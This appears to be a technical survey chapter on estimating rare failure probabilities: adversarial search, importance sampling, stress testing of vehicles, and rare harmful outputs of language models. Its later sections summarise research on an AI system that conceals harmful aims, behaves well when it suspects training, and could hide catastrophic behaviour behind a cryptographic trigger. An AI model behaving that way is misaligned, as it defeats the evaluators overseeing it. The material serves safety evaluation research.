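Adversarial failure search looks directly for catastrophes missing from the sample instead of extrapolating from ordinary costs. An algorithm chooses the conditions of each episode, observes the outcome and moves towards conditions that seem more dangerous until the policy fails. This can find in minutes a failure that plain sampling would take days to reach, but it doesn't necessarily show how often that failure occurs.

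### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) separates failure search from risk estimation. Failure search stops at the first failure, and its efficiency is measured by the expected number of episodes needed to reach it. Risk estimation must produce an estimate close to the true failure probability $p$.

An adversarial search can find a failure without showing how often that failure occurs. Suppose one driving policy crashes on icy bends, which occur in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, and another crashes only on icy bends during an earthquake, which occur in 1 of every billion. A search that can set the conditions freely might find either crash within ten episodes. The number of episodes it needs depends on how good the search is, so it can be similar for both policies even though the first is a million times more likely to crash.

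A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose it draws conditions $x$ from a proposal distribution $q$, and let $f_*(x)$ be the probability that the policy fails under condition $x$. After $n$ clean episodes, the $3/n$ rule bounds the failure rate under $q$. Converting this to a bound under the true distribution $P$ requires the largest importance weight, $M = \max_x P(x)/q(x)$:

$$p=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f_*(x)\ \le\ M\sum_x q(x)f_*(x)\ \le\ \frac{3M}{n}.$$

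If half of the search's episodes use the true distribution, $M$ is at most 2, and 1,000 clean episodes show that $p$ is below 0.6%. If the search never tries some condition that occurs in reality, $M$ is infinite and the search gives no bound on $p$, however long it runs. Many search algorithms don't record $q$ at all, so nobody can calculate $M$.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops statistical tests that remain valid when each result influences the choice of the next case. In simulations with a weakness planted in a model's chemistry answers, adaptive auditors detected it much more often than auditors who fixed their plan in advance. But finding more failures does not show how often failures occur. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) reports that adaptive strategies achieved 66% to 86% of an ideal search's result with a budget of 50 tests,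 and cautions that finding more failures does not make them representative.

### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues assume that the evaluator can choose an episode's starting condition, such as the shape of a racetrack, but can neither control nor observe the remaining randomness. A failure predictor is a learned model, $f(x)$, that approximates $f_*(x)$. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest search would run the condition with the highest failure probability over and over until the agent failed. With an imperfect predictor, the highest score of all may just be an error, so the search spreads its attempts:

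1. Draw a large set of starting conditions from the true distribution.
2. Score them all with the predictor, which requires no simulation.
3. Run the agent from the condition with the highest score.
4. Repeat with a new set until the agent fails.

The predictor is hard to train because trained agents rarely fail. In one task, keeping a simulated humanoid standing, a typical trained agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 test episodes, more than the agent's whole training, would provide only about three falls. Uesato and colleagues instead used the log of the agent's training, during which earlier versions of the agent fell far more often. The predictor receives the starting condition, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise that the algorithm had added to the agent's actions.

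A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability of agent version $\theta$ factorises as

$$f_*(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ describes how difficult a condition is and $h$ how fragile the agent is. An early version that fails 100 times as often supplies 100 times as many examples from which to learn $g$. The final agent's $h$ remains hard to learn, but the search doesn't need it, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

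The second task was a driving game in which the agent fails by hitting a wall. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents on each task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, plain sampling (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, predictor (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Simulation time to first failure, plain sampling | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
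| Simulation time to first failure, predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction in episodes | about 14 times | 34 times |

*An estimate counts as successful if it lies within a factor of three of the true rate, and the episode counts are those needed for a 95% success rate.*

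Simply replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training usually found a humanoid failure in about 10,000 episodes. However, one humanoid agent no longer failed from any of those conditions, although it still fell from other starting poses.

### Why the best proposal uses a square root

The predictor speeds up risk estimation much less than it speeds up search, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search only has to find the easiest one to trigger. The estimator is ordinary importance sampling, but chance events during the episode change the best proposal distribution. If the evaluator draws everything that decides the outcome, the ideal proposal for estimating a failure probability is the true distribution restricted to failures. Here the evaluator does not draw the chance events, so the same starting condition can lead to a failure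 in one episode and not in the next.

Let $C$ be 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. The variance of the estimate depends on the average of $(wC)^2$, where $w$ is the importance weight. Since $C^2=C$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2C]=\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2f_*(x)}{q(x)}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is smallest when

$$q(x)\propto P(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)},$$

which gives a value of $\big(\sum_x P(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}\big)^2$.

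If every condition has some chance of failure, the more obvious choice of sampling in proportion to $P(x)f_*(x)$, so that a condition twice as dangerous appears twice as often, has exactly the same variance as plain sampling ($q=P$), because the sum equals $p$ in both cases.

For example, suppose 1% of starting conditions are dangerous and fail 1% of the time, while the rest fail once in a million episodes. Sampling in proportion to $Pf_*$ devotes 99% of episodes to the dangerous conditions. A failure from any other condition then has a weight of about 100, and these rare failures account for nearly all the variance. Sampling in proportion to $P\sqrt{f_*}$ instead divides the episodes about equally between the two groups, which lowers that weight to about 2 and reduces the required number of episodes by a factor of about 25. If the starting condition completely determines the outcome, $f_*$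 is always 0 or 1 and equals its square root, so sampling in proportion to $Pf_*$ is again optimal.

To sample from this proposal, the evaluator draws a condition from the true distribution and accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. The evaluator then weights each failure in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. The constant of proportionality is the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over the true distribution, which the evaluator can compute without running the agent. Errors in the predictor increase the variance but don't bias the estimate, as long as every condition under which the agent can fail has a nonzero score.

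Uesato and colleagues argue that their results show good coverage, since missing failures would have made the weighted estimates vary enormously. They could check this because they had also run 5 million plain episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. Without such a reference, stable estimates are weak evidence of good coverage, as the left-turn tests of the cross-entropy method showed. The check is also lenient, because an estimate that missed half the risk would still fall within the allowed factor of three of the truth. However, the predictor kept its advantage when they used a stricter tolerance.

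Better risk estimates also help in choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues tried to identify the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, taken from different points in training. Under plain sampling, 36 of the 50 never failed, so there was no basis for choosing among them even after 500,000 episodes. The predictor-based estimates led to a version that averaged more than three times as many episodes between failures. Confirming this took 8 million plain episodes, or 231 days of processor time. The confirmation runs also showed that reliability rose and fell during training, so keeping the last version would not have been a safe way to choose.

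### When the final agent fails differently

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones. The predictor then gives the new failures low scores, so the search doesn't try them and the risk estimate usually omits them.

The search rule makes this worse by selecting so strongly. On the humanoid task it runs only the best of 10,000 conditions. If the predictor ranks a condition above 99% of the others, the chance that this condition has the highest score in its set is

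$$0.99^{9{,}999}\approx 2\times10^{-44}.$$

The search therefore never tests a failure that the predictor rates as only fairly dangerous. Yet when the set was made ten times larger, the search found its first failure about twice as fast. Stronger selection helps the search find failures that the predictor can identify, but makes it less likely to find others.

Some precautions help. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, so the risk estimate includes more conditions. The humanoid predictor also gives higher scores to conditions unlike any in its training data. The evaluator can also run plain sampling alongside the search and use the plain-sampling estimate if that sampling finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes. But if neither method finds the new failure, the only valid bound is the $3/n$ bound from the plain episodes.

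In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much failures change during training. They reran 4,547 recorded configurations of a simulated parking task with the final agent. About 60% of the configurations recorded as failures now passed. Twenty configurations that had passed earlier now failed, and these made up about 30% of the final agent's failures in this set. A list of old failures would not contain those 20, but a predictor could still find them if they resemble configurations that had failed before.

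DreamTest replaces the usual predictor with a world model, a neural network that learns to simulate the task. Earlier predictors used only each configuration and whether it passed. The world model also learns from the individual steps in the training log, predicting what the agent will observe and do next, when the episode will end and whether it will fail. To score a configuration, DreamTest generates several episodes with this model and combines their predicted failures. Xu, Wang and colleagues then ran the most promising configurations in the real simulator and counted only failures absent from the log. With the same simulation budget, the best searches found 29% more new failures than the strongest competitor on parking, 22% more on a humanoid task and 79% more on a driving task. The failures also covered a wider range of behaviours. Like the earlier predictors, the world model learns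 what a failure looks like from recorded failures, so it depends on those being informative.

Another option is to correct the predictor during testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a predictor on a substitute agent, then uses test results from the real agent to reduce the difference between predicted and actual failure probabilities. The correction requires some informative results, which tests without failures do not provide.

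There is also evidence that unrelated agents can share failures. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett et al., 2019) studied agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had reached human-level performance on average, but optimising the maze layout produced surprisingly simple mazes in which they failed to reach the goal. Other agents, including some with significantly different architectures, failed in the same mazes. This supports using one agent's failures to learn about another's, but it also means that a second agent may be a poor backup for the first. Because the search targeted the worst mazes, it does not show how often ordinary random mazes would cause such failures.

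Relatedness does not help if the search can't control the cause of the failure. Suppose the sensor fault in the running example strikes at random during an episode, whatever the starting condition. Then $f_*(x)$ is 1 in 10,000 for every $x$, so all conditions rank equally, and even with a perfect predictor the search needs 10,000 episodes on average to find a catastrophe. To find one sooner, it has to control what happens during the episode.

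### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing gives it that control. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, present it as a way to find the most likely path to a failure in systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where random events make some failures unavoidable. A second reinforcement learning agent takes the place of the environment. At each step it chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another pilot's manoeuvre. If $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the true probability of that disturbance in state $s_t$, the agent tries to solve

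$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the system failing.}$$

*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes a reward that turns the search for failures into a learning problem. The agent receives $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$ at every step and a bonus if the system fails. If the system survives, the agent receives a penalty equal to the smallest distance to failure during the episode. The step rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole disturbance sequence, so the most probable failure earns the highest total reward. The tester needs a probability model for the disturbances and a measure of distance to failure, but doesn't need to know how the system works internally.

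Lipkis and Agogino point out that the search usually returns small variations on a single failure. They also explain why the probability of the sequence it finds is not a failure rate. Suppose a million similar sequences of gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 10 billion, lead to the same crash. The crash then happens once in 10,000 episodes, but the search returns one sequence with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. A reader could easily mistake that number for proof that the risk is exceptionally low.

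Their solution uses the trained adversary as a proposal distribution for importance sampling. The adversary becomes a failure policy, which maps each state to the disturbance most likely to lead to failure. At each step the sampler draws a disturbance from the true distribution and, 95% of the time, shifts it by the failure policy's output. Importance weights then correct for the shifts.

They tested this on a simple model of an aircraft that drifts in gusty wind as it approaches a runway and does not steer. The aircraft can miss the runway on either side, and a formula gives the exact probability of a miss, $4.02\times10^{-13}$. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million sampled episodes, the estimate was $3.25\times10^{-13}$, or 19% too low, with a standard error of $1.38\times10^{-13}$. Plain sampling would take more than a trillion episodes on average to produce one failure.

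The result is impressive for such a small probability, but the weights still multiply from step to step and can become very large. An undertrained adversary is a more serious problem because, according to Lipkis and Agogino, it consistently leads to underestimates of the failure probability, so stopping training too soon tends to make the system look safer than it is. When the weighted estimate is unreliable, they suggest taking the upper limit from a separate run of plain sampling.

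Two years later, Lipkis and Agogino's *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* replaced importance sampling with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The chain starts from the failure that the adversary found, which avoids a long search for a first failure. A series of intermediate distributions, similar in purpose to those in neural bridge sampling, then connects ordinary episodes to failing ones. The method estimates the logarithm of the failure probability, so its error is expressed as a factor. On a drifting aircraft with a failure probability of about 1 in 100 billion, 10 million simulations gave an estimate 13% too low, with a standard error of a factor of about 1.8. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates tended to be too high by about 0.7 standard errors. This example had only one kind of failure, so it did not test whether the chain would find a second kind.

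In another test, a programming mistake kept a hovering drone from correcting its drift along a diagonal. Ten million ordinary episodes produced no failures, but the adversary learned to exploit the mistake in about 10,000 episodes.

### A test on a commercial truck

These are small simulated problems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies failure search to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The software chooses paths using a hierarchy of rules and numerical optimisation rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but it is far more reliable than the simple driver models in earlier tests. In the scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position.

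Warner and colleagues compared plain sampling with adaptive stress testing and with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates samples by gradually removing noise. The diffusion method generates sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that bring a truck closest to a car, retrains the model on those and repeats.

| Method | Test episodes | Share ending in collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the sensor errors |
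|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

*Each of the two search methods also used 1,000 training episodes.*

The 2,000 plain episodes show with 95% confidence that collisions occur in fewer than 0.15% of episodes under the assumed noise. The percentages for the search methods are not failure rates, and the search results don't tighten that bound. Warner and colleagues chose the noise to represent the worst sensor that a safety specification would allow, so a real sensor should cause fewer collisions.

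Adaptive stress testing found many more collisions, but they were far less likely. The difference in average log-probability corresponds to about 600 orders of magnitude in probability density, though some of it may come from differences in episode length. This is surprising for a method designed to find the most likely failure. The reward explains part of it, because the penalty for avoiding a collision is so large that almost any collision scores better than none, however improbable. When Warner and colleagues reduced that penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 in preliminary tests, the collision rate fell from 96% to 72% and the collisions became much more probable.

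The adversary also repeated similar patterns of error, while the diffusion model found more varied collisions. The diffusion model produced only nine, however, and in four of them the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car. The other five point to faults in the planner and may be more useful to a developer than hundreds of repeats of one implausible failure.

### Why training on found failures leaves a tail

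Developers often add the failures they find to the training data. This practice, called adversarial training, can substantially reduce the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which made failures about 20 times rarer. Their search still found a crash in 3 to 11 episodes on average, depending on the agent. None of the few training tracks that could also occur in the tests caused a crash when replayed, so the agents had learned to handle those tracks but still crashed on others.

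Concentrating on failures can also make a policy worse at ordinary tasks. He and colleagues illustrate this with a small classification problem and two training sets of equal size. One set covered ten kinds of exceptional case but repeated a single region of ordinary cases, and the other did the reverse. On exceptional cases that only the first set covered, the model trained on that set scored 77.2% and the model trained on the second scored 45.4%. On ordinary cases, they scored 70.8% and 92.4% respectively. He and colleagues therefore kept their walking robot's original policy alongside the specialist for dangerous situations.

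The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues more broadly that adversarial training cannot eliminate the risk of rare catastrophes. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest a design capable of large-scale harm. A red team searches for inputs that provoke such suggestions, and the developer trains the assistant until those inputs no longer provoke them. The paper gives three reasons why a catastrophe could still happen.

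Users may try inputs that the red team never considered. The largest importance weight in the earlier bound is then infinite, so a search that finds no failures doesn't limit the risk.

Some users may also search harder than the red team did and have more resources. Suppose each attempt has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. A red team that makes 100,000 attempts will find nothing about 90% of the time, but 100 million attempts by users would cause about 100 catastrophes. The Center therefore suggests treating the red team as a random process that generates inputs, and estimating the probability that it produces a catastrophic one. That probability can be above zero even when every attempt so far has failed.

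The third reason applies to a capable system that has harmful aims and conceals them. It may behave well whenever it suspects it is in training, so more training of the same kind would reinforce good behaviour only under those conditions. A failure predictor may have no failures to learn from, because earlier versions of the system may also have behaved well in every recorded episode.

The Center hopes to detect such a system from its mistakes. If the system occasionally fails to detect that it is in training, it is slightly more likely than a harmless system to behave catastrophically on the red team's inputs. This difference might be far too small to find by search, so the Center proposes estimating it from the structure of the network, without producing a catastrophic input. Wu and Hilton later tested such estimates on small language models. The Center concedes that some triggers would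 defeat this approach as well. For example, a system could behave catastrophically only when given the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day. If the red team can't produce the solution, any estimate based on the red team's inputs will miss this trigger.

### Refuting a safety claim

For these reasons, a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, but finding a failure is strong evidence against it and often the easiest evidence to obtain. One reproducible failure disproves the claim that a policy never fails, however much the search covered. Uesato and colleagues defend their method partly on these grounds, since plain sampling on a practical budget often has little chance of revealing any failure.

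A search can also disprove a claim about a rate if the evaluator knows how often the failing condition occurs. In the running example, suppose a search tries various equipment faults and discovers that a sensor fault leads to a catastrophe. Maintenance records show that this fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. The evaluator runs three new episodes with the fault, and all three end in catastrophe. With 95% confidence, the fault then causes a catastrophe at least

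$$0.05^{1/3}\approx 37\%$$

of the time. Each catastrophe costs 1,000,000, so the fault adds at least 37 to the expected cost, which is already above the limit of 25. Plain sampling would need 10,000 episodes on average just to see the first catastrophe. If the records might overstate the frequency of the fault by a factor of two, three repetitions are not enough, but ten catastrophes in ten repetitions would still put the expected cost above the limit.

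## Rare outputs of language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and each action adds that token to the text. An episode is one complete answer. If $x$ is the input and $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the answer is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

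Anyone with full access to the model can compute every factor in an output's probability exactly. This suits importance sampling, because nobody has to guess how often a gust of wind or a sensor fault occurs. Rare failures also matter more when a model is used heavily. A model that gives a billion answers a day and fails once in a billion answers averages one failure a day.

Let $f_*(x)$ again be the probability of failure, now for input $x$. Its average over all inputs is the overall failure probability $p$, which can be small for two different reasons. Suppose model A always fails on one input in a million and never on the others, while model B has a one in a million chance of failing on every input. Both have the same $p$. Blocking the bad input would fix model A but not model B. Someone who repeats an ordinary input a million times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure from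 B, but will get none from A.

### Failures that depend on the input

Research on the first source began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton had the model always choose its highest-scoring token, which removed all randomness from the answer, so $f_*(x)$ is either 0 or 1. The inputs were random strings, such as English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. The model "failed" if it chose one particular harmless token, the target, as the next token. To measure the true rates by brute force, Wu and Hilton ran three small models, with one, two and four layers, on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They then picked targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

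Each estimator could use about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce, on average, fewer than one example of even the most common target.

Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. Both rely on the logit, the score that the model gives to each possible next token. The simpler one changes the probability of each input token separately:

$$q_i(x_i)\propto D_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

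where $D_i(x_i)$ is the token's original probability, $s_i(x_i)$ is its estimated effect on the target's logit and $T$ controls the strength of the change. It cannot represent combinations, such as a target that the model chooses only when the last two input tokens match. The other sampler scores whole inputs by the target's logit and explores them by a random walk that replaces one token at a time.

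The remaining two estimators extrapolate from activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, and never need to find a failing input. One measures how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, fits a normal curve to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would close. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each input's final activations into two parts, $a$ and $b$, and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. With $n$ inputs, the estimate is

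$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j):\ a_i+b_j\ \text{selects the target}\}.$$

About 65,000 inputs give 4.3 billion combinations of the two parts. If both parts contribute equally to a failure with probability $p$, roughly $1/\sqrt p$ inputs are enough to detect it, instead of $1/p$. But the estimate is correct only if the parts are independent, and the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

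| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to logit gaps | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

*Average loss over the eight input distributions, as Wu and Hilton measured it. Lower is better.*

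Importance sampling beat extrapolation on all three models. The recombination method eventually stopped improving with extra samples, which suggests its main problem was the independence assumption.

Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation. A model might output a cryptographic hash of its input, a code designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular value. Importance sampling would then estimate that value's probability as zero, but the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

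### Scoring an estimate

The ranking in the table depends on how the loss treats errors. Ordinary squared error is no use here, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event has an error of only $10^{-18}$. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1,$$

which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. It is also much harsher on estimates that are too low. Relative squared error, $(\hat p/p-1)^2$, has the opposite bias. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that an underestimate can never cost more than 1 on that measure. They instead report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimates from the truth in 95% of repeated runs.

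Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of losses with an adjustable balance:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a parameter of the loss, not a CVaR level. With $\varepsilon=0$, setting $\alpha=2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting $\alpha=1.5$ gives a loss that penalizes tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates equally.

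| Estimate | Itakura–Saito ($\alpha=2$) | Symmetric ($\alpha=1.5$) | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| 1,000 times too low | 992 | 59 | 1 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 | 81 |
| 1,000 times too high | 5.9 | 59 | 998,001 |

*The first two columns assume $\varepsilon=0$.*

Importance samplers often estimate a probability of zero because they find no failing input. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton passed every method's estimates through a fitted formula, $a\hat p^{\,c}+b$, before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting $a$, $b$ and $c$ requires the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. They instead use a small positive $\varepsilon$, which makes the loss for a zero estimate large but finite. With the value they use for the symmetric loss, the loss for a zero estimate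 is about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000.

A good loss should also reward honesty about uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million. The average, about 1 in 20,000, is what matters for expected cost, and it also minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. The expected symmetric loss is lowest at about 1 in a million, which is 50 times smaller. Parulekar and Liu are right that their weighting gives no reason to misreport a known probability, but it does give an uncertain evaluator a reason to misreport. This favours $\alpha=2$ for a constraint on expected cost.

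### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to activations. Its severity score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so a failure occurs when the score reaches zero. The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations from real inputs, keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them to restore the original number, and makes small random changes to separate the copies. It repeats these steps about 23 times for a one-in-a-billion event. The changes follow an explicit, adjustable heavy-tailed distribution that approximates the language model's activations. This distribution replaces the recombination method's independence assumption.

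They tested it on Wu and Hilton's benchmark without the fitted formula, after correcting a bug in the code for the recombination method.

| Method | Symmetric loss: 1, 2 and 4 layers | Loss with $\alpha=2$: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| Recombined activations | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 857 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
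| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Splitting does best under the symmetric loss, though only barely on the two-layer model. When the loss penalises underestimates more heavily, recombination does best on all three models, because its errors tend to be overestimates, which that loss hardly penalises. The splitting estimates are closer to the truth overall but vary more between targets, and a few that are thousands of times too low dominate the average loss.

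The older ranking also reverses, and recombination now does better than both importance samplers. Much of the reversal comes from the samplers' estimates of zero, and the samplers' losses fall steeply if $\varepsilon$ is larger. The two papers therefore differ less in their findings about the estimators than in how they treat a search that finds nothing.

The splitting method's worst errors come from the tail distribution it assumes. Parulekar and Liu tried four tail distributions on 12 targets, using random hexadecimal strings, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. These made up 92% of estimates with a normal distribution, about 8% with the default heavy-tailed one, and none with a still heavier tail. The sampler can also reach activations that no real input would produce. Each estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as one from recombination.

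The benchmark's ground-truth probabilities are imprecise for the rarest targets. A one-in-a-billion target appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its estimated probability has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer had the lowest symmetric loss on every model.

### Unlucky draws for a fixed input

Deployed models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, none disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The study first took each model's most predictable answer to each request, then drew 10,000 random answers to each.

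| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore does not mean that most of its answers are harmful. But a single harmless answer is only weak evidence that repeated attempts would not produce a harmful one.

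Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is a modified copy of the model that fails more often. To keep the importance weights stable, they can blend the copy's token probabilities with those of the original model, or switch to the original after a certain number of tokens, so that every later token has a weight of 1. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests, using a form of the cross-entropy method.

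The resulting estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method also needed fewer samples to estimate how often two models flattered users or made things up, and the reduction was largest where such answers were rarest.

These comparisons cover only probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 plain answers are too few to measure much rarer outputs. The main comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. Some of the importance-sampling estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, but the experiments don't test whether the modified copy covers the possible failures well enough to support such a figure.

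Errors by the automatic judge matter more as failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, even a model that never fails will appear to fail at about that rate, however many answers the evaluator samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that a judge misses.

Even when a failure happens by chance, its probability depends on the input. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harm. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when people ask for the same thing in different words.

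### Scarce failures and uneven weights

Yang and colleagues separate the two ways in which a modified copy can give a poor estimate. Let $r$ be the share of the copy's answers that fail. With $N$ answers, the squared relative error is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term reflects scarcity and shrinks as the copy fails more often. The second reflects uneven weights. If $P(y\mid F)$ and $q(y\mid F)$ are the probabilities of a particular failing answer, among all failures of the original and of the copy respectively, then

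$$\chi^2=\sum_{y\in F}\frac{P(y\mid F)^2}{q(y\mid F)}-1.$$

It is zero when the copy produces different failures in the same proportions as the original.

Suppose a model fails in 1 in 100 million answers and the copy fails in half of its answers. If the copy's different kinds of failure occur in the same proportions as the original model's, 128 answers give a relative error of 9%. Plain sampling would need about 13 billion answers to do as well. Suppose instead that the original model fails in two equally likely ways, but 99.9% of the copy's failures are of one kind. Then $\chi^2$ is about 249, and the relative error rises to nearly 200%. In 94% of samples, the second kind of failure never appears and the estimate is about half the true value. Even if the copy failed in every answer, the relative error would be about 140%.

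Their method, iterative unalignment, trains the copy to balance these two terms. It rewards the copy for moving towards the failure and penalises it for departing from the original model's token probabilities. The reward comes from a surrogate, a smooth signal that rises as the failure becomes more likely, so training can begin before the copy has produced any failures. The surrogate may also be high for some harmless answers, which only wastes samples. But if it is low for some kinds of failure, the copy may undersample them, and the penalty cannot correct this.

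Yang and colleagues base the penalty on a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends mainly on answers that the copy produces often. They do not use $\chi^2$ directly because its largest contributions come from failures that the copy seldom produces, which are usually missing from a batch. The algorithm strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights cannot show coverage of failures that never appeared.

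To check estimates of such small probabilities, they chose events whose true rates they could calculate well. In the main test, the event is that a particular token $v$ appears anywhere in the answer. Each ordinary answer contributes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\pi(v\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,\mathbf 1\{v\ \text{has not yet appeared}\},$$

which averages exactly to the event's probability. Every answer gives a positive value for every token in the vocabulary, even if the token never appears. This shortcut made the reference values accurate to about 1% for the rarest events, but it needs a structure that most real failures lack.

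Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training of the copy. After that training, each estimate on the smaller model needed only 128 answers. For an average event in this range, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Such estimates can distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but they are too imprecise for enforcing a limit with a narrow margin.

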